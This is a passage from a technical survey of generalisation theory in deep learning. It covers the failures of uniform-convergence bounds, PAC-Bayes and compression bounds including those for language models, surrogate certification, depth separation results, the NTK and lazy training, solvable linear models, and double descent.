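Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that a bound can increase with more training data, when it should fall along with the error. They trained networks with five layers of width 1,024 on handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training when the network classified 99% of the examples correctly with a margin of at least 10.

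Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), so ten times as much data reduced it by a factor of 2.7. But the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the layers' spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. Two norm-based bounds for deep networks therefore grew at least as fast as n^0.68 despite the √n in their denominators, so ten times as much data increased them by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

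Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of norm could solve the problem. They constructed a case in which no bound based on two-sided uniform convergence gives a useful guarantee, even if the function class contains only the functions that training produces. The classifier is linear, with no hidden layer, so these bounds can fail without depth or nonlinearity. The construction has six steps.

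1. Each input has a few signal coordinates and p noise coordinates. The signal is 2yu, where y = ±1 is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 32/p.
2. Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 per example to increase y times the output. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become Σyᵢξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the noise in example i.
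3. On a new example, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y to the output. The noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/p). With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 noise coordinates, this is 1, so the classifier is wrong only when the noise outweighs a signal four times its standard deviation. That happens for about 0.003% of new examples.
4. On a training example, the weights also contain that example's own noise. This adds y‖ξᵢ‖², about 32y, and makes the output about 36y. The training error is zero.
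5. Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, leaving the signal and the label alone. The output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every example in this mirrored set wrong.
6. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored set was as likely to be the training set as the original. A uniform bound with confidence 1 − δ may ignore a fraction δ of possible training sets, but it must ignore the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most ¼, at least half of all training sets remain together with their mirror images. For a classifier trained on one of these, the bound must cover its error of 1 on the mirror image as well as its generalisation error of nearly 0. It must therefore allow a difference of nearly 1.

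A standard norm-based bound has the same problem. In this example the weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the Rademacher term is 2 × 6√n × 5.7/(36√n), or about 1.9, for any n if p grows in proportion to n.

A second experiment produced the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere each input came from. To make the mirrored set, Nagarajan and Kolter moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label. The network's test error fell as they added training data. But it misclassified every point in the mirrored set, even when the set had about 60,000 points.

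The theorem does not cover bounds that limit only how far generalisation error can exceed training error, because on the mirrored set training error exceeds generalisation error. Nagarajan and Kolter know of no existing technique that is purely one-sided, and they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, usually stated in one direction, are nearly vacuous in their examples. The theorem also does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and it proves failure only in particular examples. They conjecture that deep networks in general combine a simple overall fit with tiny fluctuations around the training points.

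### Why no measure is tight everywhere

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a broader limit in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*. It concerns formulas that estimate generalisation error from the training set, the trained function and the class it came from. Such a formula is uniformly tight if its estimate is close to the true error with high probability for every training algorithm and every data source that some function in the class labels perfectly.

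If the class has a large VC dimension d and the number of training examples n is at most d/2, no formula can reliably estimate the generalisation error for every data distribution and learning algorithm. For any formula, there are distributions and algorithms where the estimate is wrong about half the time by roughly (d − n)/(4d) or more, which is at least 1/8.

The argument compares two learners. The inputs are drawn uniformly from d points that the class shatters, and the true labelling is chosen at random. The n training examples reveal the labels of at most n points, and the other labels remain random. A learner that picks at random among the functions that fit the data therefore has an average error of at least (d − n)/(2d). The second learner returns a fixed function whenever it fits the data, and its error is zero if that function is the true one. The formula receives the same kinds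 of training set and function from both learners, so it cannot distinguish them, and its estimate must be wrong for at least one of them by about half the difference between their errors.

Making the formula depend on the algorithm used avoids this argument but introduces a trade-off. Suppose two groups of sources often produce training sets that look alike, and no algorithm can learn every source in both groups. An algorithm that learns one group well must then fail on much of the other, and it may be impossible to tell from the training set which group it came from.

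The example uses arithmetic modulo a prime q. Each function multiplies the input variables by fixed coefficients, adds the products and takes the remainder after division by q. Any two different functions disagree on a fraction 1 − 1/q of all possible inputs, so with q = 11, a learner that returns one of them has an error of either 0 or 91%. When a learner is biased towards a linear subspace of these functions and has fewer examples than input variables, any estimate of its error can be off by at least 45 percentage points with a probability of more than 40%.

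In these theorems, "overparameterised" means that, for a given collection of sources and a given n, no algorithm reliably achieves low error across the collection. It does not refer to the number of weights. The VC result also assumes 0–1 loss and finite sets of inputs and labels. Whether ordinary image or language problems fit the definition depends on which sources the collection includes. If it includes every labelling of the images, as in the VC result, the definition applies, but most of those labellings are as meaningless as the random labels used by Zhang and colleagues.

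The theorem therefore allows a bound to be tight on a particular network and data set. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state which sources or algorithms it is meant to be tight for. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds their results cover. A held-out validation set avoids the limit because it provides information that the formula lacks.

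### Bounds for networks with random weights

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network that draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q for every prediction. One must fix a prior P before seeing the training data, but Q may depend on the data. For a loss between 0 and 1, a standard form says that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

average R ≤ average R_S + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

where both averages are over weights drawn from Q. The bound is small if noisy weights still classify the training set well and Q is close to P. The distribution Q can be wide where the loss is flat, which usually keeps the divergence KL(Q‖P) low.

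The divergence has to be very small compared with the number of weights. With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats already adds about 22 percentage points to the bound. For the small Inception network, 5,000 nats is only 0.003 nats per weight. If P and Q have Gaussian noise of the same width, the root-mean-square distance of the weights from the centre of the prior can then be only about 8% of the noise's standard deviation.

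Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, minimised a PAC-Bayes bound over Q, the distribution over the network's weights, instead of evaluating the bound after ordinary training. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for deep stochastic networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Langford and Caruana had used the approach in 2001 for networks with two hidden units.

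Unlike earlier theories, this method does not assume that the network is linear or shallow. It measures how sensitive a particular network is to noise in its weights, and changes the network to make it less sensitive. The guarantee covers the noisy network, whose error can differ from that of the original. The method links generalisation to flat regions of the loss, but does not explain why gradient descent ends up in them.

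### Compressed language models

Compression bounds adapt the proof for finite classes by giving functions with short descriptions a larger share of the permitted failure probability δ. For a model that takes q bits to store and a loss with range Δ, this gives

R ≤ R_S + Δ√[(q ln 2 + 2 ln q + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

A model with 124 million weights of 16 bits each takes about 2 billion bits to store. With 10 million independent training documents, the square-root term in the bound is about 8.3. Reducing it to 0.1 would require compressing the model to about 36 kilobytes, nearly 7,000 times smaller than its original size.

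Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, compressed models strongly enough to get the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. Their method, SubLoRA, restricts the parameters of a LoRA update to the form Pw, where P is a fixed matrix and w is a much shorter vector, so only w has to be learned and stored. The bound on the error rate of the model's top guess for the next token was vacuous with LoRA alone but non-vacuous with SubLoRA.

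In this approach each document counts as one example, and its loss is the model's average number of bits per token. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) develops bounds that treat each token as an example instead, which makes n much larger. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the usual inequality for independent examples does not apply.

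These bounds require the model to have a short description, rather than few layers or linear activations. The model can be nonlinear and of any depth, provided that someone finds a compressed version that still predicts well. The bound applies to this compressed version. It shows that the regularities in the training text have a simple description, but it does not explain how ordinary training finds a good model, because ordinary training does not search through compressed models.

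### Certifying a network through a simpler one

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify the original network without changing it. They train a second model, the surrogate, for which a good bound is available. The network can be wrong where the surrogate is right only if the two disagree, so

error of the network ≤ error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree

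The probability of disagreement does not involve the true labels, so one can bound it by applying the exact binomial formula for coin tosses to unlabelled examples that were not used in training.

They tested this on a convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and on ResNet18, an 18-layer network with about 11 million weights, for CIFAR-10. All figures below are percentages, and the bounds hold with 99% confidence.

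| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.50 | 5.84 |
| Norm-based bound | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| Bound from a partition of the inputs | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.79 | 17.4 |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.45 | 35.1 |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83 | 28.1 |

For CIFAR-10, the total bound for ResNet18 was 35.1%, of which 20.2 points came from the compressed surrogate's own bound and 14.9 from its disagreement with ResNet18. The partition bound guarantees no better performance than random guessing among ten classes.

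The best figures depend more on held-out data than on any property of deep networks. For the surrogate trained on a random subset, the remaining labelled examples act as an ordinary test set. The other two surrogates also start from a network trained on part of the data, and training on the rest changes them very little. In the PAC-Bayes case for CIFAR-10, the divergence from prior to posterior was 1.62 nats, much less than the confidence term ln(2√n/δ), which is about 10. The compressed update took only about 30 bytes.

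Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. With labels, one could instead test ResNet18 on these images directly. At an error of 5.84%, that test would give an upper limit on its error of about 6.4% with the same confidence, compared with 17.4% for the best surrogate. The surrogate method is useful when unlabelled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive.

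The method also works for language models, though less tightly. Bazinet and colleagues trained DistilBERT (66 million weights) and GPT-2 (124 million) to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss of 0.010 but a looser bound of 0.152, because its surrogate imitated it less well. The same disagreement bound can compare two large models when neither has a useful guarantee of its own. For versions of these models with weights rounded to 4 bits, it bounded the change in error rate at about 2 percentage points.

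These are guarantees for one trained model. The theorem holds for any two predictors, however they were obtained, so it doesn't explain why training succeeded.

### Bounds based on learned features

Two theories from 2026 are designed to use what the network has learned, without compressing it or replacing it with a surrogate. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives each trained network its own complexity instead of one value for the whole class. This complexity is based on the negative logarithm of the prior probability of the set of functions within a distance ε of the trained one. The quantity resembles the volume of near-optimal weights in singular learning theory, but it is centred on the trained function and uses a finite distance instead of the limit of large n.

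For fully connected networks, this leads to a gap of at most order

√[(1/n) Σₗ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁) eₗ₋₁]

where dₗ is the width of layer l and eₗ₋₁ is the effective dimension of the features entering it, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably over the data. A layer can have full-rank weights and still contribute little if its inputs occupy few directions. The bound contains no product of norms and needs no infinite-width approximation.

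The expression gives a useful number only when the features are very compressed. With five layers of width 1,000 and 50,000 examples, it is 1.4 at an effective dimension of 10 and 0.45 at an effective dimension of 1, before constants and logarithms. Li and Xu report compression of this order in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where most layers had an effective rank close to zero. They also found that their complexity measure decreased as networks grew, which matches the behaviour of real networks better than VC or norm-based bounds do.

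The simplified formula omits a universal constant, so it does not certify an error rate for any particular network. Li and Xu's unconditional theorem also uses features averaged over the unknown data distribution, so the bound cannot be computed from the training sample alone. They prove a version that can be, provided the important feature directions can be estimated accurately enough from the sample, but leave open how to verify this condition from regularity properties of the features. The theory explains why a network with compressed features would generalise, but it does not prove that gradient descent finds such networks, which is an experimental observation.

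Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, avoid uniform convergence by studying stability. They ask how much the predictions change, on average, when one replaces a single training label with a fresh one. For Gaussian label noise of variance σ², the average squared change is at most

4σ² E[e] / n

where e is an effective dimension of the trained model. In a model that is linear in its weights, with a penalty of strength c on their squared length, e is Σⱼ [μⱼ/(μⱼ + c)]², where the μⱼ are the variances of the features in their principal directions. A direction counts fully if its variance is far above c and hardly at all if it is far below. For a nonlinear network, the features are the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the trained weights, and the formula also includes the curvature of the loss. With an effective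 dimension of 100, 10,000 examples and unit noise, the limit is 0.04.

Uniform stability fails the random-label test because it does not depend on the labels. This average version avoids that problem because it uses the trained features and the curvature, which change with the labels. The theorem covers networks of any depth, but it requires a smooth local minimum of the penalised loss and predictions that vary regularly as the labels change. It needs further conditions for ReLU networks.

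The theorem also treats the inputs as fixed, so it bounds the error only on new noisy labels for the same inputs. A network could do well on these labels and still fail on new inputs. It bounds an expectation over training sets, so it does not guarantee the performance of a single trained network. The theorem takes as given whichever local minimum the algorithm selects, so it does not explain why training selects one with a small effective dimension.

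## Whether results for linear and shallow networks carry over to deep nonlinear ones

If a theorem about linear or shallow networks is correct, its conclusion also holds for deep networks that resemble the simpler ones in the respects that the proof uses. The theorem's correctness is rarely in dispute. One can test the resemblance by checking where the proof uses linearity, a small number of layers, or an idealised account of training.

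### What the activation changes

Stacked linear layers compute only linear maps, so they cannot represent even the exclusive or (XOR), which equals 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Any linear map plus a constant satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0). For XOR the left side would be 0 and the right side 2. The best least-squares fit outputs ½ for all four inputs, and more linear layers do not improve it. Two ReLUs in one hidden layer compute XOR exactly:

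max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Eldan and Shamir, 2015) gives a similar network for the parity of M bits, with M + 1 threshold units in one hidden layer. The K/2n error formula for linear networks measures how far the fit is from the best linear map. For a target like XOR, most of the error is the difference between that map and the target, and the formula omits this difference.

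The singular-value argument behind the formulas for linear networks has no direct nonlinear counterpart. It relies on being able to rotate the hidden units without changing the network's function, which lets us choose coordinates in which the components of the map do not interact. With a ReLU, rotating the hidden units can change the function. For example, a ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we rotate the vector counterclockwise by 90 degrees, apply the ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1).

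The rule of keeping the largest components fails too. In a linear network, the best fit with one hidden unit is part of the best fit with two, but this is not always true of ReLU networks with biases. For example, if the target is y = |x|, with x uniform between −1 and 1, the only exact fit with two units is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), apart from rescaling. Either unit alone has a mean squared error of 1/6, whereas a single unit that outputs ½ for every input has an error of 1/12, so neither is the best network with one unit.

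Aoyagi's theorem extends some of the linear theory to a single layer of ReLUs by applying the linear formula to groups of units. For subspace Bayes, Nakajima and Watanabe said only that they expected nonlinearity to raise the error.

### Functions that need depth

With a nonlinear activation, extra layers do add functions, and some of these are out of reach for shallow networks of any practical width. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved this using a sawtooth. Its building block is the tent map

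m(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying m repeatedly doubles the number of straight pieces each time. Twenty applications take 40 ReLUs and produce 1,048,576 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one piece, so an exact copy would need at least 1,048,575 units.

Telgarsky's theorem also rules out close approximations. For every k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose output differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from that of any ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. With k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and no network with 20 layers and a million units can approximate it more closely than that. Zhao gives a version in which the number of layers grows only as k².

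The proof relies on counting how often a function crosses a given level. Along any line, the output of a ReLU network with U units in ℓ layers can do so at most about 2(2U/ℓ)^ℓ times, which for 1,000 units is 2 million with two layers and 2 × 10²³ with ten. A function with far fewer crossings than the sawtooth must be on the wrong side of the level for nearly half of the teeth.

Eldan and Shamir compared networks with one and two hidden layers. They call these 2-layer and 3-layer networks, whereas *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) counts only the hidden layers. The target function depends almost entirely on the Euclidean norm of the input vector. A network with two hidden layers can approximate it with width of order M^(19/4), where M is the input dimension, because the first layer can approximate the square of each input and the second can apply a function of one variable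 to the sum. With one hidden layer, the mean squared error stays above a fixed constant unless the width grows exponentially with M.

The lower bound comes from Fourier analysis. Each hidden unit varies in only one direction of input space, so once the network is weighted by the data density, its Fourier transform lies in narrow tubes around lines, one for each unit. In high dimensions, a moderate number of tubes covers almost none of a large sphere, but the target's transform spreads evenly over such spheres.

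Telgarsky's construction works even with a single input variable, but the slope of the sawtooth doubles with every application of m. Eldan and Shamir's function is much less steep, with a slope that grows only polynomially in M, but their theorem uses a specially chosen distribution of inputs in many dimensions.

Both results concern approximation. They undermine any formula that assumes a shallow network can represent the target function, because if the target needs depth, more data will not remove the shallow network's error. They don't establish how many examples either network needs. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2024) proves that depth-3 networks can learn some functions from a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension, while depth-2 networks need exponentially many. In that setting, the reverse never happens. The functions again oscillate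 faster as the dimension grows, and the effect of the training algorithm remains an open question.

### What gradient descent can find

Gradient descent may fail to learn a function that a deep network can represent. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved that gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn a class of functions unless three-layer networks can approximate it at least slightly better than an output of zero everywhere. Telgarsky's sawtooth, an extreme example of a function that needs depth, does not meet this condition, so deep networks do not learn it by gradient descent.

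The theorem assumes a standard random initialisation and a polynomial number of weights and training steps. The three-layer network in the comparison may be extremely wide, so the result does not show that a shallow network of ordinary size would do as well.

*Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) also points out that the property that makes a function hard for shallow networks to approximate can make it hard for gradient methods to learn with deep ones. It studies an easier target, the indicator of a ball, which is 1 inside the ball and 0 outside. This function can still be hard for networks of depth 2 to approximate. In experiments it describes, networks of depth 3 learned ball indicators better than networks of depth 2, even when the shallower ones had many more weights.

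Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, found a class of functions for which depth helps gradient descent itself. In their main example, the target depends on √M directions among M Gaussian inputs. It combines polynomials of degree two and three in those directions into one number and applies tanh to the result. They compared how many examples different learners need, up to constants and logarithms:

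- A kernel method, which uses fixed features, needs M² examples to do better than guessing and M³ to capture the cubic terms.
- A network with one hidden layer finds the √M relevant directions from M^1.5 examples. It then fits a cubic approximation in those directions, and the next terms require M³.
- With two hidden layers, M^1.5 examples are enough to learn the whole function. The second hidden layer computes the single number that matters, and the last layer only has to fit a curve in one variable.

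For M = 10,000, M^1.5 is a million and M² is 100 million. The proof trains the layers one at a time on fresh data and uses a modified gradient step for the second layer. Simulations that trained all layers at once in the ordinary way suggested the same mechanism. Dandi and colleagues consider deep linear networks too simple to capture this kind of learning, and the example supports this view, because linear layers could pick out the √M directions but could not form the polynomials.

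Every local minimum of a linear network is global, so one can often ignore the path that training takes. The Bayesian results go further and replace training with an exact posterior. Neither simplification is reliable for deep nonlinear networks. Barbier and colleagues, for example, had to start their sampler close to the teacher's weights to reach the better of two solutions.

The learning rate η, which has no role in a posterior, also affects which solution gradient descent reaches. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which the largest curvature of the training loss rises to about 2/η and stays there. Along a direction with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance grows if h exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.01, gradient descent therefore cannot settle in a minimum with curvature above 200, even if the weights there fit the data well.

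### Linear in the input or linear in the weights

"Linear" describes two different simplifications in this literature.

| Model | Linear in the input | Linear in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, y = cx | yes | yes |
| Linear network, y = bax | yes | no |
| Linearised network | no | yes |
| Ordinary network, y = bφ(ax) | no | no |

A linearised network replaces a network f(x, w) with its first-order approximation around the initial weights w₀:

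f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

where ∇ denotes the derivatives with respect to the weights. It can compute XOR, which a linear network cannot. But its error surface for squared loss is a simple bowl, without the saddle points of a linear network. A theorem about linear networks and a theorem about linearised ones do not add up to a theorem about ordinary networks, which have both kinds of nonlinearity at once.

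Training a linearised network amounts to linear regression with the derivatives ∇f(x, w₀) as features. The inner product of these features for two inputs is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x, w₀) · ∇f(x′, w₀)

If the network's initial output is zero and it is trained on squared error with small steps, it predicts Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y at an input x, where X denotes the training inputs and y their targets. This prediction can be computed without simulating training.

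The approximation becomes exact for networks of any depth if the width H goes to infinity and the weights start at a scale of 1/√(number of inputs to the layer). Training then spreads the required change over so many weights that none has to move far. With 10,000 hidden units, each unit changes by only about 1%, but together they change the output as much as the task requires. The kernel and the hidden representation of each input stay fixed. Theorists call this the lazy regime, as opposed to the rich regime, in which training changes the representations.

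The NTK analysis therefore does not require linear activations or few layers, but it assumes that the network does not learn features during training.

### How much data the kernel needs

For some targets, the NTK predicts far worse data efficiency than real networks achieve. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a target that is a single neuron, φ(w·x). A network with one hidden neuron learns it from about M ln M examples, while the error of the corresponding kernel method stays above a fixed level for any number of examples polynomial in M. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) gives the general reason, which is that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the NTK does no better than a polynomial kernel and cannot adapt to a target that depends on only a few directions.

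Kernel methods nevertheless match networks on some image tasks. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the target depends on M₀ of the M directions, and the inputs have variance r² in those directions and 1 in the rest. A kernel method then behaves as if the inputs had dimension

max(M₀, M/r²)

and needs roughly this number raised to the power ℓ to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ. With M = 10,000, M₀ = 10 and ℓ = 2, it needs about 100 million examples if r² = 1, but only about 10,000 if r² = 100. In images, most of the variation and most of the information about the label lie in the same low-frequency components, which helps the kernel.

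One test of this explanation used 60,000 small pictures of clothing. On the original images, a two-layer network and the kernel methods had similar accuracy. Adding noise to the high-frequency components of both training and test images made the inputs vary more evenly in all directions. Accuracy fell for every method, but much faster for the kernel methods than for the network.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how fast test error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in synthetic pictures, and compared it with the infinite-width NTK and with the "empirical" NTK, which is computed from the network's initial weights at its actual width. In each case the test error fell roughly as n^(−β).

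| Model | β | Increase in data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 9.6 times |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical NTK | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed its width by a factor of 64 or trained it with higher and lower learning rates. With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. A kernel computed after training performed better than the initial one, and it kept improving as the network trained on more data. These observations are consistent with the network learning features that the initial kernel lacks. The comparison covers two image tasks with two classes each, and they do not claim that the results hold for every data set.

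Comparing networks under lazy training can lead to the wrong conclusion about depth. In the experiments of *Is deeper better?* (2020), a network with seven hidden layers generalised better than one with a single hidden layer when both used a very small learning rate, which keeps training lazy. When each network used its best learning rate, the shallow one generalised better.

These failures do not count against infinite-width theories in general. Simon and colleagues explain that shrinking the output weights in proportion to 1/H instead of 1/√H forces the hidden weights to move further, and the resulting limit includes feature learning. The theory of this limit shows how to set the learning rate of a wide network from experiments on a narrow one. Simon and colleagues also cite evidence that language models stay close to the linearised regime when fine-tuned, so the linearised theory may describe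 some real training well.

### The case for solvable models

Defenders of linear networks argue that some of what happens during deep learning comes from having several layers of weights, and that researchers should study these effects first in models without other complications. They do not claim that the error formulas for linear networks hold for deep nonlinear ones.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, supplied the main example. They found exact solutions for training in deep linear networks, which show long plateaus followed by rapid drops in error, as in simulations of nonlinear networks. For two layers with small, balanced initial weights and uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, each singular component follows the same equation as in Fukumizu's analysis of overtraining. With γ for the component's singular value in the target,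 s for its current strength, s₀ for its initial strength and a suitable unit of time,

ds/dt = 2s(γ − s), which gives s(t) = γ / [1 + (γ/s₀ − 1)e^(−2γt)]

The factor s appears because each layer's gradient is proportional to the other layer's weights, so a weak component grows slowly until both layers have built it up. With s₀ = 0.001, a component with γ = 4 reaches 99% of its final strength at t = 1.6. By then, one with γ = 1 has reached only 2.4%. In ordinary linear regression on the same inputs, both would approach their final values at the same rate from the start.

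This order of learning also explains why the error in Fukumizu's networks with surplus units was lowest partway through training. *Neural networks* (2023) describes as a gold standard for understanding deep learning an exact solution for training and generalisation error over time, and notes that linear networks make one possible. Saxe and colleagues present linear networks as a starting point, but acknowledge that these networks lack an important aspect of practical deep learning systems.

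In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers study the dynamics of layered weights first, and turn to nonlinear activations only once the limits of the layered models are clear. They trace several phenomena of deep learning to the feedback between layers in Saxe's equation.

One example is emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability during training. Nam and colleagues describe a model whose output is Σ aₖbₖgₖ(x), where each function gₖ solves one subtask, here computing the parity of certain bits. Some subtasks are much more common in the data than others. After calibration on the first subtask, the model predicted when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the rest as training time, data or network size increased. This is good evidence about timing, but the model is given the functions gₖ in advance, while the ReLU network has to learn them, and no linear network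 could compute them from the bits.

Another is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but begins to do well on new data only much later. Nam and colleagues review an account in which the network starts in the lazy regime, where it overfits, and later enters the rich one. In a linear toy model, training is lazy when the initial weights are large relative to the target. This suggests testing the account by scaling down the network's output. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, doing so removed the delay both for a small network learning handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Such an intervention is stronger evidence than similar learning curves.

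Nam and colleagues also identify a difference between linear and ReLU networks. In a two-layer linear network, training either layer alone makes the dynamics linear. With ReLUs, training only the last layer is still lazy, but training only the first can produce feature learning. They accept that explaining some phenomena may require nonlinear activations.

Simon and colleagues compare solvable networks to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists use to build intuition about more complicated systems. They want accurate average-case predictions rather than worst-case bounds, so a model can be useful to them without giving any guarantee. They also point out that linearised networks need too much data, and that each solvable model that is nonlinear in both inputs and weights captures only part of the behaviour. The first open problem they list is finding a solvable model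 of genuinely deep, nonlinear learning.

One of their examples shows how a result can carry over in a weaker form. When a two-layer linear network y = BAx follows gradient descent with very small steps, the matrix AAᵀ − BᵀB never changes. The reason is that replacing A with GA and B with BG⁻¹ leaves the function, and so the loss, unchanged. A ReLU network allows only part of this freedom, because one can multiply the weights a into a hidden unit by a positive number α and divide the weights b out of it by α. The loss is therefore flat in that direction, which means

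a · ∂L/∂a = b · ∂L/∂b

Under gradient descent with very small steps, ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² change at the same rate, so ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² stays constant. With 20 hidden units, the linear network has 210 conserved quantities, and the proof shows which 20 of them the ReLU network keeps.

### Double descent in linear regression

In double descent, test error rises as a model gains parameters, peaks where the model can only just fit the training data, and falls again as the model grows further. Classical statistics predicts the rise, because the model has enough parameters to fit the noise, but not the later fall. The same peak appears when the model stays fixed and the amount of data changes, and linear regression reproduces this behaviour exactly.

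Take M uncorrelated Gaussian inputs, a true coefficient vector θ and noise of variance σ². With more examples than inputs, the earlier formula σ²M/(n − M − 1) gives the expected squared error beyond the noise. With fewer examples than inputs, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. If we choose the shortest, the error is

‖θ‖²(1 − n/M) + σ²n/(M − n − 1), for n < M − 1

The first term is the error from the part of θ that the data do not determine, and the second is the error from fitting noise. The table gives the total error for M = 100, ‖θ‖² = 4 and σ² = 1. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 4.

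| Examples | 10 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 3.7 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

When n is close to M, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions. Fitting the noise exactly then requires huge coefficients in those directions, which ruin the predictions for new inputs. This does not happen when n is well above or below M. Adding parameters beyond the peak also reduces the noise term. With 100 examples, it falls from 11.1 with 110 parameters to 0.11 with 1,000.

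In linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights converges to the solution with the smallest norm, because every step is a combination of the training inputs. This explains how a model with more parameters than examples can predict well without an explicit penalty.

The account extends to linearised networks and kernels, where it can also predict where the peak will be. In Dandi and colleagues' simulations of kernel regression, the peak appeared when the number of examples equalled the number of features in a quadratic kernel, which is M(M − 1)/2 + M + 1 for M inputs, or 5,051 when M = 100. A deep network that learns features has no such fixed number, so the regression account cannot predict where its peak will be, though it explains why there may be one.

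### Guarantees, mechanisms and patterns

A numerical guarantee, a mechanism or a qualitative pattern might carry over from a simple network to a deep one, and the evidence for each is different.

Numerical results carry over worst because they depend on all their assumptions at once. Adding ReLUs to the running example of 50 inputs, 30 outputs and 20 hidden units leaves 1,580 free parameters instead of the linear network's 1,200, because only 20 rescalings are redundant. Even if the classical theory held in every other respect, the expected error at n = 60,000 would be 0.0132 nats instead of 0.0100. The NTK covers deep nonlinear networks, but it predicted the wrong rate of improvement in Vyas and colleagues' main experiment. Bounds proved directly for deep nonlinear networks don't need to be carried over, although random labels and the failures of uniform convergence limit what they can show.

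Some mechanisms carry over, but each has to be checked separately. A reduced form of the conservation law has been proved for ReLU networks. The timing of subtasks in a two-layer ReLU network and the grokking experiments provide evidence for feedback between layers. Surplus units also fit noise in nonlinear networks, and Fukumizu's tanh example suggests that they fit more of it than in linear ones. But shrinking each singular component by its own factor has no known equivalent in networks with a nonlinear activation between layers.

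Qualitative patterns carry over most often. Plateaus followed by sudden progress, simple functions learned before complicated ones, and double descent all appear in both simple models and deep networks. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) finds that the alignment between a task and the network's initial NTK ranks tasks well by how hard they are for deep networks. The kernel can therefore help compare tasks even where it predicts the wrong error.

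However, a shared pattern is weak evidence for a shared cause. Feedback between two layers produces a long plateau followed by rapid improvement, but a slow search for a useful feature would do the same. Patterns can also reverse, as the advantage of depth did when the learning rate changed.

### Testing whether a mechanism transfers

To show that a mechanism transfers, an experiment should change the supposed cause and compare the size of the effect with a prediction made in advance. Saxe's equation allows such a test. One could train ReLU networks on a target that is the sum of several independent subtasks, each simple enough to learn from fixed random features, and change the strength γ of one subtask.

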